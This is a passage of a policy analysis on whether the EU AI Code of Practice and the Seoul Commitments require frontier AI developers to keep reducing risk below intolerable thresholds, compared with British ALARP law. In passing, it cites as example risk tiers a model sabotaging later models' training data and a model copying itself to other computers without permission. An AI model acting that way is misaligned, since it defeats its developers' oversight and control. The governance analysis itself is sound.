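Under Measure 4.2, the company may develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. This goes further than the Seoul Commitments, which require only monitoring at that stage.

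Measure 4.2 makes no exception for especially useful models, so the Code has an upper limit that benefits do not override. As in the Seoul Commitments, each company sets this limit itself and could consider benefits when doing so. But it must justify its criteria to a public authority, which the Seoul signatories did not promise to do.

### Why a safety margin is not a middle region

A safety margin resembles a middle region because it covers risks that are below the threshold but still call for action. The invented company, whose threshold is a 1% yearly chance of a £1 billion attack, shows how the two differ. Suppose the company doubts its estimates and therefore accepts an estimated chance of no more than 0.5%. Package A then fails because it leaves a 0.9% chance, while Package B passes because it leaves 0.2%. So far, the Code and ALARP give the same result.

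Suppose the company finds a Package C, which leaves a 0.4% chance and costs £1 million a year less than B. The Code lets the company choose C, because 0.4% is within its limit. B would prevent £2 million more expected harm a year than C for an extra £1 million, so both ALARP and plain proportionality would require B.

The margin can also be stricter than ALARP. If the best safeguards left a 0.6% chance, and reducing it to 0.5% would cost £500 million a year, the company could not proceed under its own limit. The British scheme would allow it to proceed, because the risk would be below the intolerable line of 1% and a reduction worth £1 million a year would not justify spending £500 million. In effect, the margin moves the intolerable line from 1% to 0.5%. The company cannot proceed above the new line, whatever it would cost to reduce the risk, and has no further duty to weigh costs against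 benefits once the risk is below it.

Better tests would also have a different effect under each scheme. Under the margin scheme, the company could justify a smaller margin as it became more confident in its estimates, and so accept more risk, say a 0.8% chance. Under ALARP, better tests would change the company's estimate of what each safeguard is worth, but it would still have to adopt every safeguard that passed the cost test.

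The example simplifies the Code, which requires capability tiers and makes risk estimates an optional part of them. With a capability tier, a margin can mean treating a model as though it had reached the tier before tests prove it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they added stronger safeguards as a precaution. Such a precaution puts safeguards in place earlier, but it doesn't commit the developer to looking for better ones afterwards.

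### Whether "state of the art" creates a continuing duty

The best argument that the Code has a middle region rests on the phrase "state of the art". In the recitals, which introduce the chapter and guide its interpretation, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often require" them to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A developer can find a risk acceptable without conclusively ruling it out. For such risks, it would often have to use the most advanced safeguards available and replace them as the field improved. These risks would form a middle region, with the state of the art as the required standard in place of ALARP.

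Some of the measures support this reading. Measure 1.2 has signatories implement mitigations throughout a model's life, taking account of new test results and incidents, and doesn't limit this to risks that have become unacceptable. Signatories also agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

The rules on mitigation, however, appear not to require further safeguards once a risk is acceptable. In Commitment 5, companies promise "appropriate" safety mitigations to ensure that the risks are acceptable. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the intended purpose, which here is to make the risks acceptable. Similarly, in the full assessment before release, the company proceeds to mitigation only if it has found a risk unacceptable.

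The Code also requires the safety framework, model tests, and methods of modelling and estimating risk to be state of the art. Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, requires only that mitigations be appropriate and robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions). A developer must therefore use the most advanced methods to measure a risk, but not necessarily to reduce it.

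The requirement is hard to apply even for measurement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on what state-of-the-art risk modelling is. For example, experts do not agree on which AI risks suit fault trees and which suit Bayesian networks, two ways of representing how a harm might come about. The number of possible links between a model's variables also grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five variables to 45 with 10. Most modellers assume that the variables are independent, which the paper finds is rarely justified. Two developers could therefore both claim to use the state of the art and reach different conclusions about whether the same risk is acceptable.

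If the broader reading of the recital prevailed, the Code would impose a continuing duty but still have no rule for when to stop. Like HSE's technology criterion, a duty to use the state of the art takes no account of cost. The recitals encourage developers to find more efficient ways to achieve equal or better safety. That helps a company choose the cheapest route to a given level of safety, but not decide whether the next level is worth its cost. The recital on proportionality doesn't help with that decision either, because it ties scrutiny to the size of the risk without comparing a safeguard's cost with its benefit.

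The glossary sets the state of the art above "best practice", which it defines as what the developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk. The drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to only about five to 15 companies. During the debate on the draft AI Act, Fraser and Bello y Villarino had feared a standard like this, which a few competitors define for themselves.

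### The duty that disappeared from the draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, would have explicitly committed companies to use mitigations to reduce risks to acceptable levels "and further reduce systemic risk as appropriate". The final chapter omits the commitment to reduce risk further. The draft's detailed measures also differed from the final ones.

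| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of safety mitigations | Acceptable risk, and further reduction "as appropriate" | Acceptable risk |
| Standard for safety mitigations | Proportionate and state-of-the-art | Appropriate |
| Highest tier | At least one tier at which the company considers the risk unacceptable | At least one tier that the model has not reached |
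| Basis for tiers | Capabilities, tendencies, harmful outcomes, expected harm or estimates of risk | Capabilities, with other measures optional |

The first two changes are strong evidence against reading a continuing duty to reduce risk into the final text. The drafters had included that duty and a state-of-the-art standard for safeguards, but the Commission published a version without either. The drafters may not have deliberately rejected them, since they also cut the number of safety commitments from 16 to 10 and may have thought that "appropriate" covered the same requirements. But a company that stops reducing a risk once it is acceptable can now comply with the wording of Commitment 5, whereas under the draft it would also have had to consider what further reduction was appropriate.

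The draft would not have reproduced the whole British scheme. The phrase "as appropriate" gives a developer no way to decide when to stop. The closest thing to a cost test was a general drafting principle that the measures should not impose a burden "excessive in relation to the end sought". The drafters applied this principle, which resembles plain proportionality, to what the Code could demand of companies. It gave companies no basis for deciding which safeguards they could refuse.

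The change to the tiers weakened the upper limit. In one of the draft's examples, the unacceptable tier was a model that sabotages the development of later models by corrupting their training data, and the developer would have had to prevent any model from reaching it. In another, it was the ability to automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Before its model reached this tier, a developer would have needed a grade of security against theft that did not yet exist. Under the final text, a tier may simply mark the next step in capability. Measure 4.2 still stops a developer whose risks are unacceptable, but the developer no longer has to name in advance a tier at which it would consider them unacceptable.

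### Minimum security and lighter duties

The final chapter comes closest to British good practice in its rules on theft. Companies must protect unreleased model weights against insiders and outside criminals, including a team of about 10 experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. An appendix lists the measures, such as encrypting the weights, checking the backgrounds of staff with access and limiting their number. As in Britain, a company may replace a listed measure only with one that achieves the same objective.

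These measures apply regardless of the model's tier, though a company may phase them in as the model becomes more capable. They therefore set a minimum for models whose risks are well below the limit. Once a company has met the security objectives, it doesn't have to consider whether another precaution would be worth its cost.

Companies do not have to protect a model this way if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption resembles the marginal-risk clauses in company frameworks but is better justified, because stealing the weaker model would give a thief little that the public model did not. Even so, a rival can end a company's security duty by releasing the weights of a more capable model, which does not make the company's own model any safer.

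The Code also lets a company skip some requirements, including independent external testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The company must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model must have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and the company must have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

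This only partly corresponds to HSE's broadly acceptable region. It spares a company from repeating work when a new model adds little risk, but the reference model's own risk may be only just acceptable.

Models built with less computing power can fall outside the chapter. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it so that the duties apply only at the frontier of capabilities. A model could then leave the chapter's scope because other models had become more capable, as under the Seoul Commitments.

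### The AI Office and the burden of proof

The Code satisfies the fifth feature, a burden on the duty-holder to show compliance, far better than the Seoul Commitments do. By the time it releases a model, a company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, a report justifying why the risks are acceptable. The report must specify the safety margin, compare the risks with and without safeguards, and describe the conditions under which the justification would fail. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies.

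Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search. In the latter case, the company must account for the added uncertainty when it judges whether the risks are acceptable.

These documents would give the AI Office only limited help in checking for a middle region. On request, the company must explain its key decisions and why it chose particular practices. Rejecting a major safeguard might count as a key decision. But the Code does not require the company to list the safeguards it rejected with their costs and benefits, and the Office would need that list to find out whether the company had passed up a cheap improvement.

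Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers have other ways to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) says developers can rely on the chapter to meet their duties on systemic risk. The March draft, however, said that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It also summarised the Act's aim as the effective and continuous mitigation of systemic risks, without limiting this to unacceptable ones. The Commission could therefore, in principle, expect more under the Act than Commitment 5 requires, although a developer that had followed the Code would have a strong reply.

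According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than two dozen companies had signed the EU Code of Practice by December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI had also signed, although SaferAI had listed it among the Seoul signatories that had no safety framework. Meta was not on the report's list.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers therefore answer to a regulator with the authority to disagree with them, which the Seoul Commitments did not provide.

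The arrangement is still weaker than British nuclear licensing. A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release, and the Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer supplies an interim one. The Office also needs enough experts to challenge the justifications it receives. The drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

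### Governments and shared thresholds after Paris

The Code applies only to models on the EU market. The ministers in Seoul had wanted thresholds that many countries would share, but the Paris summit passed without any. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February. Its remit was to summarise the science, and it makes no specific policy recommendations.

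The report defines risk thresholds as limits that "distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks" and trigger action when a developer exceeds them. This divides risks into two regions, acceptable and unacceptable. The report also defines risk tolerance as the level of risk an organisation is willing to accept. In British terms, this definition does not specify whether the organisation must keep reducing a risk that it accepts.

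The report in effect recommends that developers use "defence in depth", meaning several independent safeguards, so that one can stop what another misses. This gives developers a reason to add protection even when a single safeguard seems sufficient. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks independently. One attack in 1,000 would get through, and a similar fourth safeguard would reduce this to one in 10,000. Whether a developer should add the fourth depends on its cost and on the harm a successful attack would do, but the report provides no test for making that decision.

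On the burden of proof, it found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The EU's enforcement powers began six months later, but they do not fill this gap, because developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

The report also reviews laws and governance initiatives. California passed rules on transparency and incident reporting, South Korea set requirements for AI in critical sectors, and China issued guidance on risk categories and countermeasures. Scientists from several countries agreed on research priorities in the Singapore Consensus, and at least 20 developers published reports on their risk management under a voluntary G7 scheme. The review mentions no level of risk or capability that governments had jointly declared severe or intolerable.

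India hosted the next AI summit that month. In his foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw described "dangerous capability thresholds" and if-then commitments (promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability) as practical ways to reduce serious failures. He called global risk management frameworks immature, with few quantitative benchmarks. But he did not propose that governments set thresholds together, and he tied safety in India and the Global South to inclusion, institutional readiness and fair access to computing power and data. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister, mentioned the Seoul summit in his foreword but not thresholds, and emphasised partnerships and research.

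The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The safety report describes the panel as covering broader concerns about AI's effects, while the report's experts concentrate on risks at the frontier. The role of both groups is to assess evidence, which could inform a threshold but would not determine how much risk countries should tolerate.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

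Campaigners sought firmer limits through the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was launched in September 2025 and attracted signatories from around the world. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the call as an appeal for clear and verifiable thresholds for universally unacceptable risks. The paper relates such red lines to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, in which governments treat some risks as categorically intolerable and prohibit them instead of managing them.

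International red lines would provide a stronger form of the first of the five features than either Seoul text does, because they would apply regardless of mitigations and no company could change them by revising its own framework. They would most resemble the rare British bans, such as the one on 2-naphthylamine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red lines are hard to agree on and enforce.

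A prohibition addresses only the unacceptable risks at the top of HSE's triangle. If governments banned models that copy themselves to other computers without permission, for instance, developers would still need to know how much to spend on making a permitted model less likely to try. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites work by Touzet and colleagues that comes closer to answering this by combining guarantees against categorically unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. Those estimates would let developers compare safeguards for risks that no red line covers, but developers would still need a rule for how far to reduce those risks.

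## Why the middle region was left unspecified

Nobody who drafted or negotiated the Seoul texts appears to have explained publicly why they contain no duty to keep reducing a risk once it is below the intolerable threshold. Any explanation must therefore be partly inferred from what officials and companies wrote about thresholds in general and from what they did next.

### What the people involved have said

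The closest thing to an inside account is *Our First Year*, written in November 2024 by Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then director and chief technology officer of the UK AI Safety Institute. They presented the threshold work as a way of defining "tomorrow's red lines", the things people do not want AI models to be able to do. Governments in Seoul had agreed that models should not exhibit certain capabilities without appropriate mitigations, and the institute was working with companies, academics and other countries to "flesh out specific thresholds". Countries would then have to agree on how to track the frontier and how to respond as models approached or crossed a threshold.

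Ilott and Leung compared the result to a reflex, which countries could rely on only if they had agreed in advance which harms concerned them and how to detect those harms. They did not discuss how far a developer should reduce a risk that is far below a threshold, and they did not mention any rejected proposal for such a duty.

The UK AI Security Institute's questions to other experts had the same emphasis. Its *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* reproduces the call for submissions that the institute sent to about 100 people from signatory companies and research organisations before a meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area that month. The institute asked how companies define thresholds, how anyone could validate them, whether they should depend on more than capabilities, and who should set them. It did not ask what a developer must do below a threshold. However, it asked how safety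 frameworks could adapt best practices from other industries, and how effective and costly different security measures are, which a developer would need to know to make an ALARP argument.

The British side probably knew about ALARP. In its 2023 paper, the UK government had offered it as a possible criterion for accepting risk. The institute organised the conference with the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Koessler and colleagues had described the British scheme in detail five months earlier. But the officials who negotiated in Seoul may not have written the 2023 paper, and there is no public sign that anyone compared the two texts.

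### A template that already existed

The best-documented explanation is that the drafters adopted the structure of existing company policies, in which reaching a threshold triggers specified safeguards. METR says it introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. By the summit, three of the 16 signatories had published detailed policies, and the Seoul Commitments had the other companies write similar ones. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) described these policies as sets of conditional red lines. Painter, METR's policy director, valued them as a roadmap for keeping safety and security in step with AI's progress. Unlike ALARP, such a roadmap gives a company no reason to look for new safeguards while its models' capabilities stay the same.

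A tight schedule may have made a ready-made structure more attractive. According to the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), the organisers told the EU only at a late stage which documents they wanted participants to sign. National delegations discussed drafts of the three government texts on 8 May, and the Commission submitted final versions, revised after their comments, on 13 May. Ministers agreed their statement nine days later, which left little time to negotiate an unfamiliar legal test. But the note doesn't cover the company pledge, and negotiations on that could have started much earlier.

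A trigger can coexist with a continuing duty, which is a problem for this explanation. Britain's exposure limits for dangerous substances combined the two, and so did the UK government's 2023 paper, which suggested ALARP in the same passage as mitigations tied to thresholds. The British government's own template therefore included the continuing duty that the Seoul texts lack.

One plausible reason is that none of the three company policies contained ALARP. If the drafters kept to what leading companies were already doing, ALARP would have been left out even if no one objected to it.

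### Nobody to judge what is reasonable

In Britain, an inspector can challenge an employer's view of what is reasonably practicable, and a court can overrule it. The Seoul Commitments gave nobody either power. British officials had also been careful to leave such judgements to the companies. The UK government wrote in 2023 that AI organisations would be "best placed to determine" which of its suggested practices applied to them. Ilott and Leung called the companies "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models" and stressed that the institute's tests were not safety certificates. Because the institute never endorses a model as safe, it would have struggled to rule that a developer was wrong to reject a safeguard.

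Without a regulator, companies could still have published which safeguards they had rejected and why. In paragraph VII, they had already promised to publish how they carried out the other commitments. They had also agreed to judge for themselves whether a risk was intolerable, which is a more consequential decision. The lack of a regulator therefore doesn't explain why the drafters included a threshold for intolerable risk but left out the duty that applies to risks below it.

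The difficulty of checking compliance may explain why a duty to reduce risk would have seemed less useful than a threshold. If a company publishes a capability threshold, outsiders can sometimes test whether a model has passed it. They are much less likely to discover that the company failed to adopt a cheap safeguard, because they do not know what its engineers considered or what each option would have cost.

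Britain considered giving the pledge legal force. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports of a planned bill that would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body. Judges might then have given "adequately mitigated" a definite meaning, as the Court of Appeal did for "reasonably practicable" in 1949. But unless Parliament added a further duty, the law would still have let a company stop reducing risk at the threshold it had set itself. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

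Another possible reason is that companies would have refused to sign an open-ended promise to spend money on safety. The pledge was voluntary, and its organisers needed competing companies from several countries to join. However, no signatory has given this reason, and Schuett and colleagues do not list ALARP among the statements on which private-sector experts disagreed with the other experts.

### Measuring risk and valuing safeguards

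Participants have said most about measurement. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, said in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds were easier to measure than quantitative risk but could miss how people would use a system after its release. Some experts at the OECD meeting in November 2024 saw a significant gap between what they knew how to measure and what they wanted to measure.

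Nuclear regulators had more means of estimating risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure by splitting it into smaller events and assigning a probability to each. The method depends on listing most of the ways a system might fail, which engineers cannot yet do for a general-purpose model used in open-ended settings.

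The difficulty of measuring risk explains why companies prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds, but it does much less to explain the missing middle region. British employers usually meet ALARP by following good practice, without calculating anything. Measurement problems also affect the intolerable line, and the companies promised to draw one anyway. It is often easier to decide that a safeguard would help than to decide whether a model's total risk is just above or below a limit.

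Some researchers thought even numerical thresholds were feasible. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's first policy by an AI policy think tank, recommended that companies set verifiable risk thresholds based on how much risk to society other industries tolerate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes later work in which assessors sort risks into broad bands instead of estimating exact probabilities, and record their assumptions. Feakins and colleagues present ALARP as a way to ease the problem that a catastrophe's severity can seem infinite, but it produces a result only after someone has put a finite value on the harm.

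A narrower measurement problem does affect the middle region. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which convened experts to work towards a standard set of risk tiers, found that companies' differing approaches made it difficult to compare how well their mitigations worked. An employer needs this kind of comparison to argue that a safeguard is not worth its cost. Without it, a developer can still recognise a cheap measure that obviously helps, but will struggle to justify rejecting an expensive one.

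Even if countries knew what a safeguard achieves, they would still have to decide how much delay or expense to accept for it. They can disagree about this even when they agree that terrorists should not get help with a biological weapon. The organisers of the Paris session on thresholds acknowledged in *Insights from the AI Action Summit* that every threshold contains value judgements, which a precise-looking probability can conceal. Schuett and colleagues found no consensus on how to justify particular thresholds. One expert at the OECD meeting pointed out that red lines might also restrict useful applications.

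Value judgements of this kind affect the intolerable line as well as the middle region, and do not fully distinguish the two. Ministers in Seoul named two dangerous capabilities but never settled how much of either was too much, so agreeing on a line was evidently hard too.

ALARP also requires less agreement than a full assessment of AI's benefits, because a developer doesn't have to value scientific discoveries or economic growth. Governments would still have had to value some very unusual harms, and either agree on a disproportion factor or leave it open, as HSE does. These are real sources of disagreement, but ministers could have stated the duty and left each country to resolve them.

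### Scope and legal tradition

Another explanation is that the Seoul Commitments were not meant to cover ordinary risks. The UK government said the promise to halt a model was for "the most extreme circumstances". Companies promised to follow current best practices for other risks, and governments had their own laws.

This explains why there were no rules on minor harms, but the middle region also contains small chances of very large harms. The hypothetical company that chose Package A faced a severe risk that its pledge covered. Domestic law was an unreliable substitute in any case. The Tony Blair Institute observed that many British regulators lacked the resources, powers and technical expertise to deal with AI.

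Differences between legal systems could also have mattered. None of the 16 original companies has its headquarters in Britain, and the European Commission, which negotiated the government texts for the EU, had opposed the British test before. It objected to ALARP for medical devices in 2010, and in *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007) it argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" gave workers less protection than European law required. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case. A negotiator who remembered these disputes might have avoided the phrase.

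No participant has mentioned this concern, though, and the structure is less distinctively British than the wording. Australia and New Zealand, which both joined the Ministerial Statement, refer to grossly disproportionate cost in their workplace safety statutes. Radiation protection in the United States and the EU follows a closely related principle, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Operators must keep doses below a legal limit and then reduce them further, taking economic and social factors into account. Swiss rules on major accidents have a middle band between acceptable and unacceptable risk. Officials from most of the participating countries could therefore have found a middle region in their own law and described the duty without the British phrase.

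The policy field the drafters drew on may have mattered more than their national law. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces intolerable-risk thresholds to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, and treats the Seoul texts as the start of the effort to set such thresholds for AI. Diplomats negotiating a weapons ban try to prohibit something entirely, whereas HSE's inspectors mostly deal with activities that will continue. People who came to AI from biological weapons policy would naturally have looked for a threshold that must not be crossed. The paper classifies the Seoul texts in retrospect, so it is not evidence of what their drafters had in mind.

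### The political turn of early 2025

Ministers had left the detailed work for the months after Seoul, when political support for it weakened. Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown* noted that Britain had made its commitments in the last days of an outgoing government, and raised the question of how a Labour government would reconcile them with its own plans.

The sharper change came in 2025. In *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa (2025) argues that Britain turned away from AI safety to align itself with American priorities. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris statement. Britain renamed its AI safety institute, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two governments also proposed a new name for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes,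 but the network rejected it. The United States did not take part in the network's second and third joint testing exercises, although Britain helped to lead them.

Thresholds were a marginal subject in Paris. The OECD and the UK institute discussed them at a scientific conference on the sidelines of the summit.

The change of policy helps to explain why ministers never produced the proposals they had promised, but it came too late to explain the omission. Ministers and companies had already settled their texts in May 2024. The OECD's consultation that summer and the British institute's questions in November also came before the change, and they did not cover the region below the line either.

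The two periods also differ less than the change of names suggests. The ministers' statement in Seoul already had "Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity" in its title, and Computer Weekly reported that the ministers wanted governments to prioritise AI investment and research funding. Rachovitsa thinks the renamed institutes now concentrate on security at the expense of risks to society and individuals. Even if she is right, biological attacks and cyberattacks are security problems, so a government concerned mainly with security would still have reason to set thresholds for them. The organisers of the Paris session were still inviting research on thresholds after the British institute changed its name.

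### Checking the explanations against later events

Each explanation leads to a different expectation about what should have happened after Seoul.

| Explanation | What one would expect after Seoul | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The drafters adopted the companies' trigger logic | Later texts refine the triggers and add little below them | Largely confirmed by company frameworks and the final EU Code |
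| There was no regulator or court to judge | A continuing duty appears once a regulator is involved | A duty appeared in a draft of the EU Code, but not in the final version |
| Risk was too hard to measure | Limits stay imprecise, and a duty appears as methods improve | Limits stayed imprecise, and methods have not improved enough to test the rest |
| Governments disagreed about costs and benefits | They agree on prohibitions before they agree on trade-offs | Campaigners concentrated on prohibitions, but governments agreed on neither |
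| The pledge covered only severe risks | Other rules deal with everything below the line | Other rules cover some lesser harms, but rarely small chances of severe ones |
| Signatories had different legal traditions | British officials keep raising ALARP while others resist | British officials named ALARP in 2023 but did not raise it in their 2024 questions |
| Politics moved away from safety | Government work stalls, while companies and the EU fill the gap | Government work stalled, and the others did not fill the gap |

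The adoption of the companies' trigger logic is the explanation that fits best. Under any of the others, more time, money and legal authority would be expected to produce a middle region. The EU Code's drafters had nine months and a regulator to enforce the result, but they still wrote a requirement to make risks acceptable, with no middle region. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on categories they had already listed. This would be expected of companies working from a list of triggers.

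Campaigners and experts outside the companies have also continued to work on where to draw the line. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed-door session at the 2025 Athens Roundtable, where 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify unacceptable risks. Some of them came from AI companies and government safety institutes. Shortly before the session, The Future Society had helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and it wanted governments to make such boundaries enforceable.

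The second explanation is the lack of a judge. A regulator alone isn't enough to produce a continuing duty, since the final EU Code has a regulator but no such duty. But the only official text on frontier AI that came close to stating one, the Code's March 2025 draft, was written for companies that would answer to a regulator. An authority may therefore be needed before anyone will write the duty down, though one draft is weak evidence for this.

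Difficulties with measurement and with valuing harm are weaker explanations than these two. They explain much of the vagueness in the upper limits but only a little of why the region below those limits was left unspecified. The narrow scope of the pledge explains even less, because so many of the risks in the middle region fell within it. Political change is the best explanation for why ministers did not deliver proposals by February 2025 or afterwards, but a poor one for what they and the companies had agreed in May 2024. Legal tradition is the weakest explanation, since ALARA had already given American and European officials a working example of the same structure.
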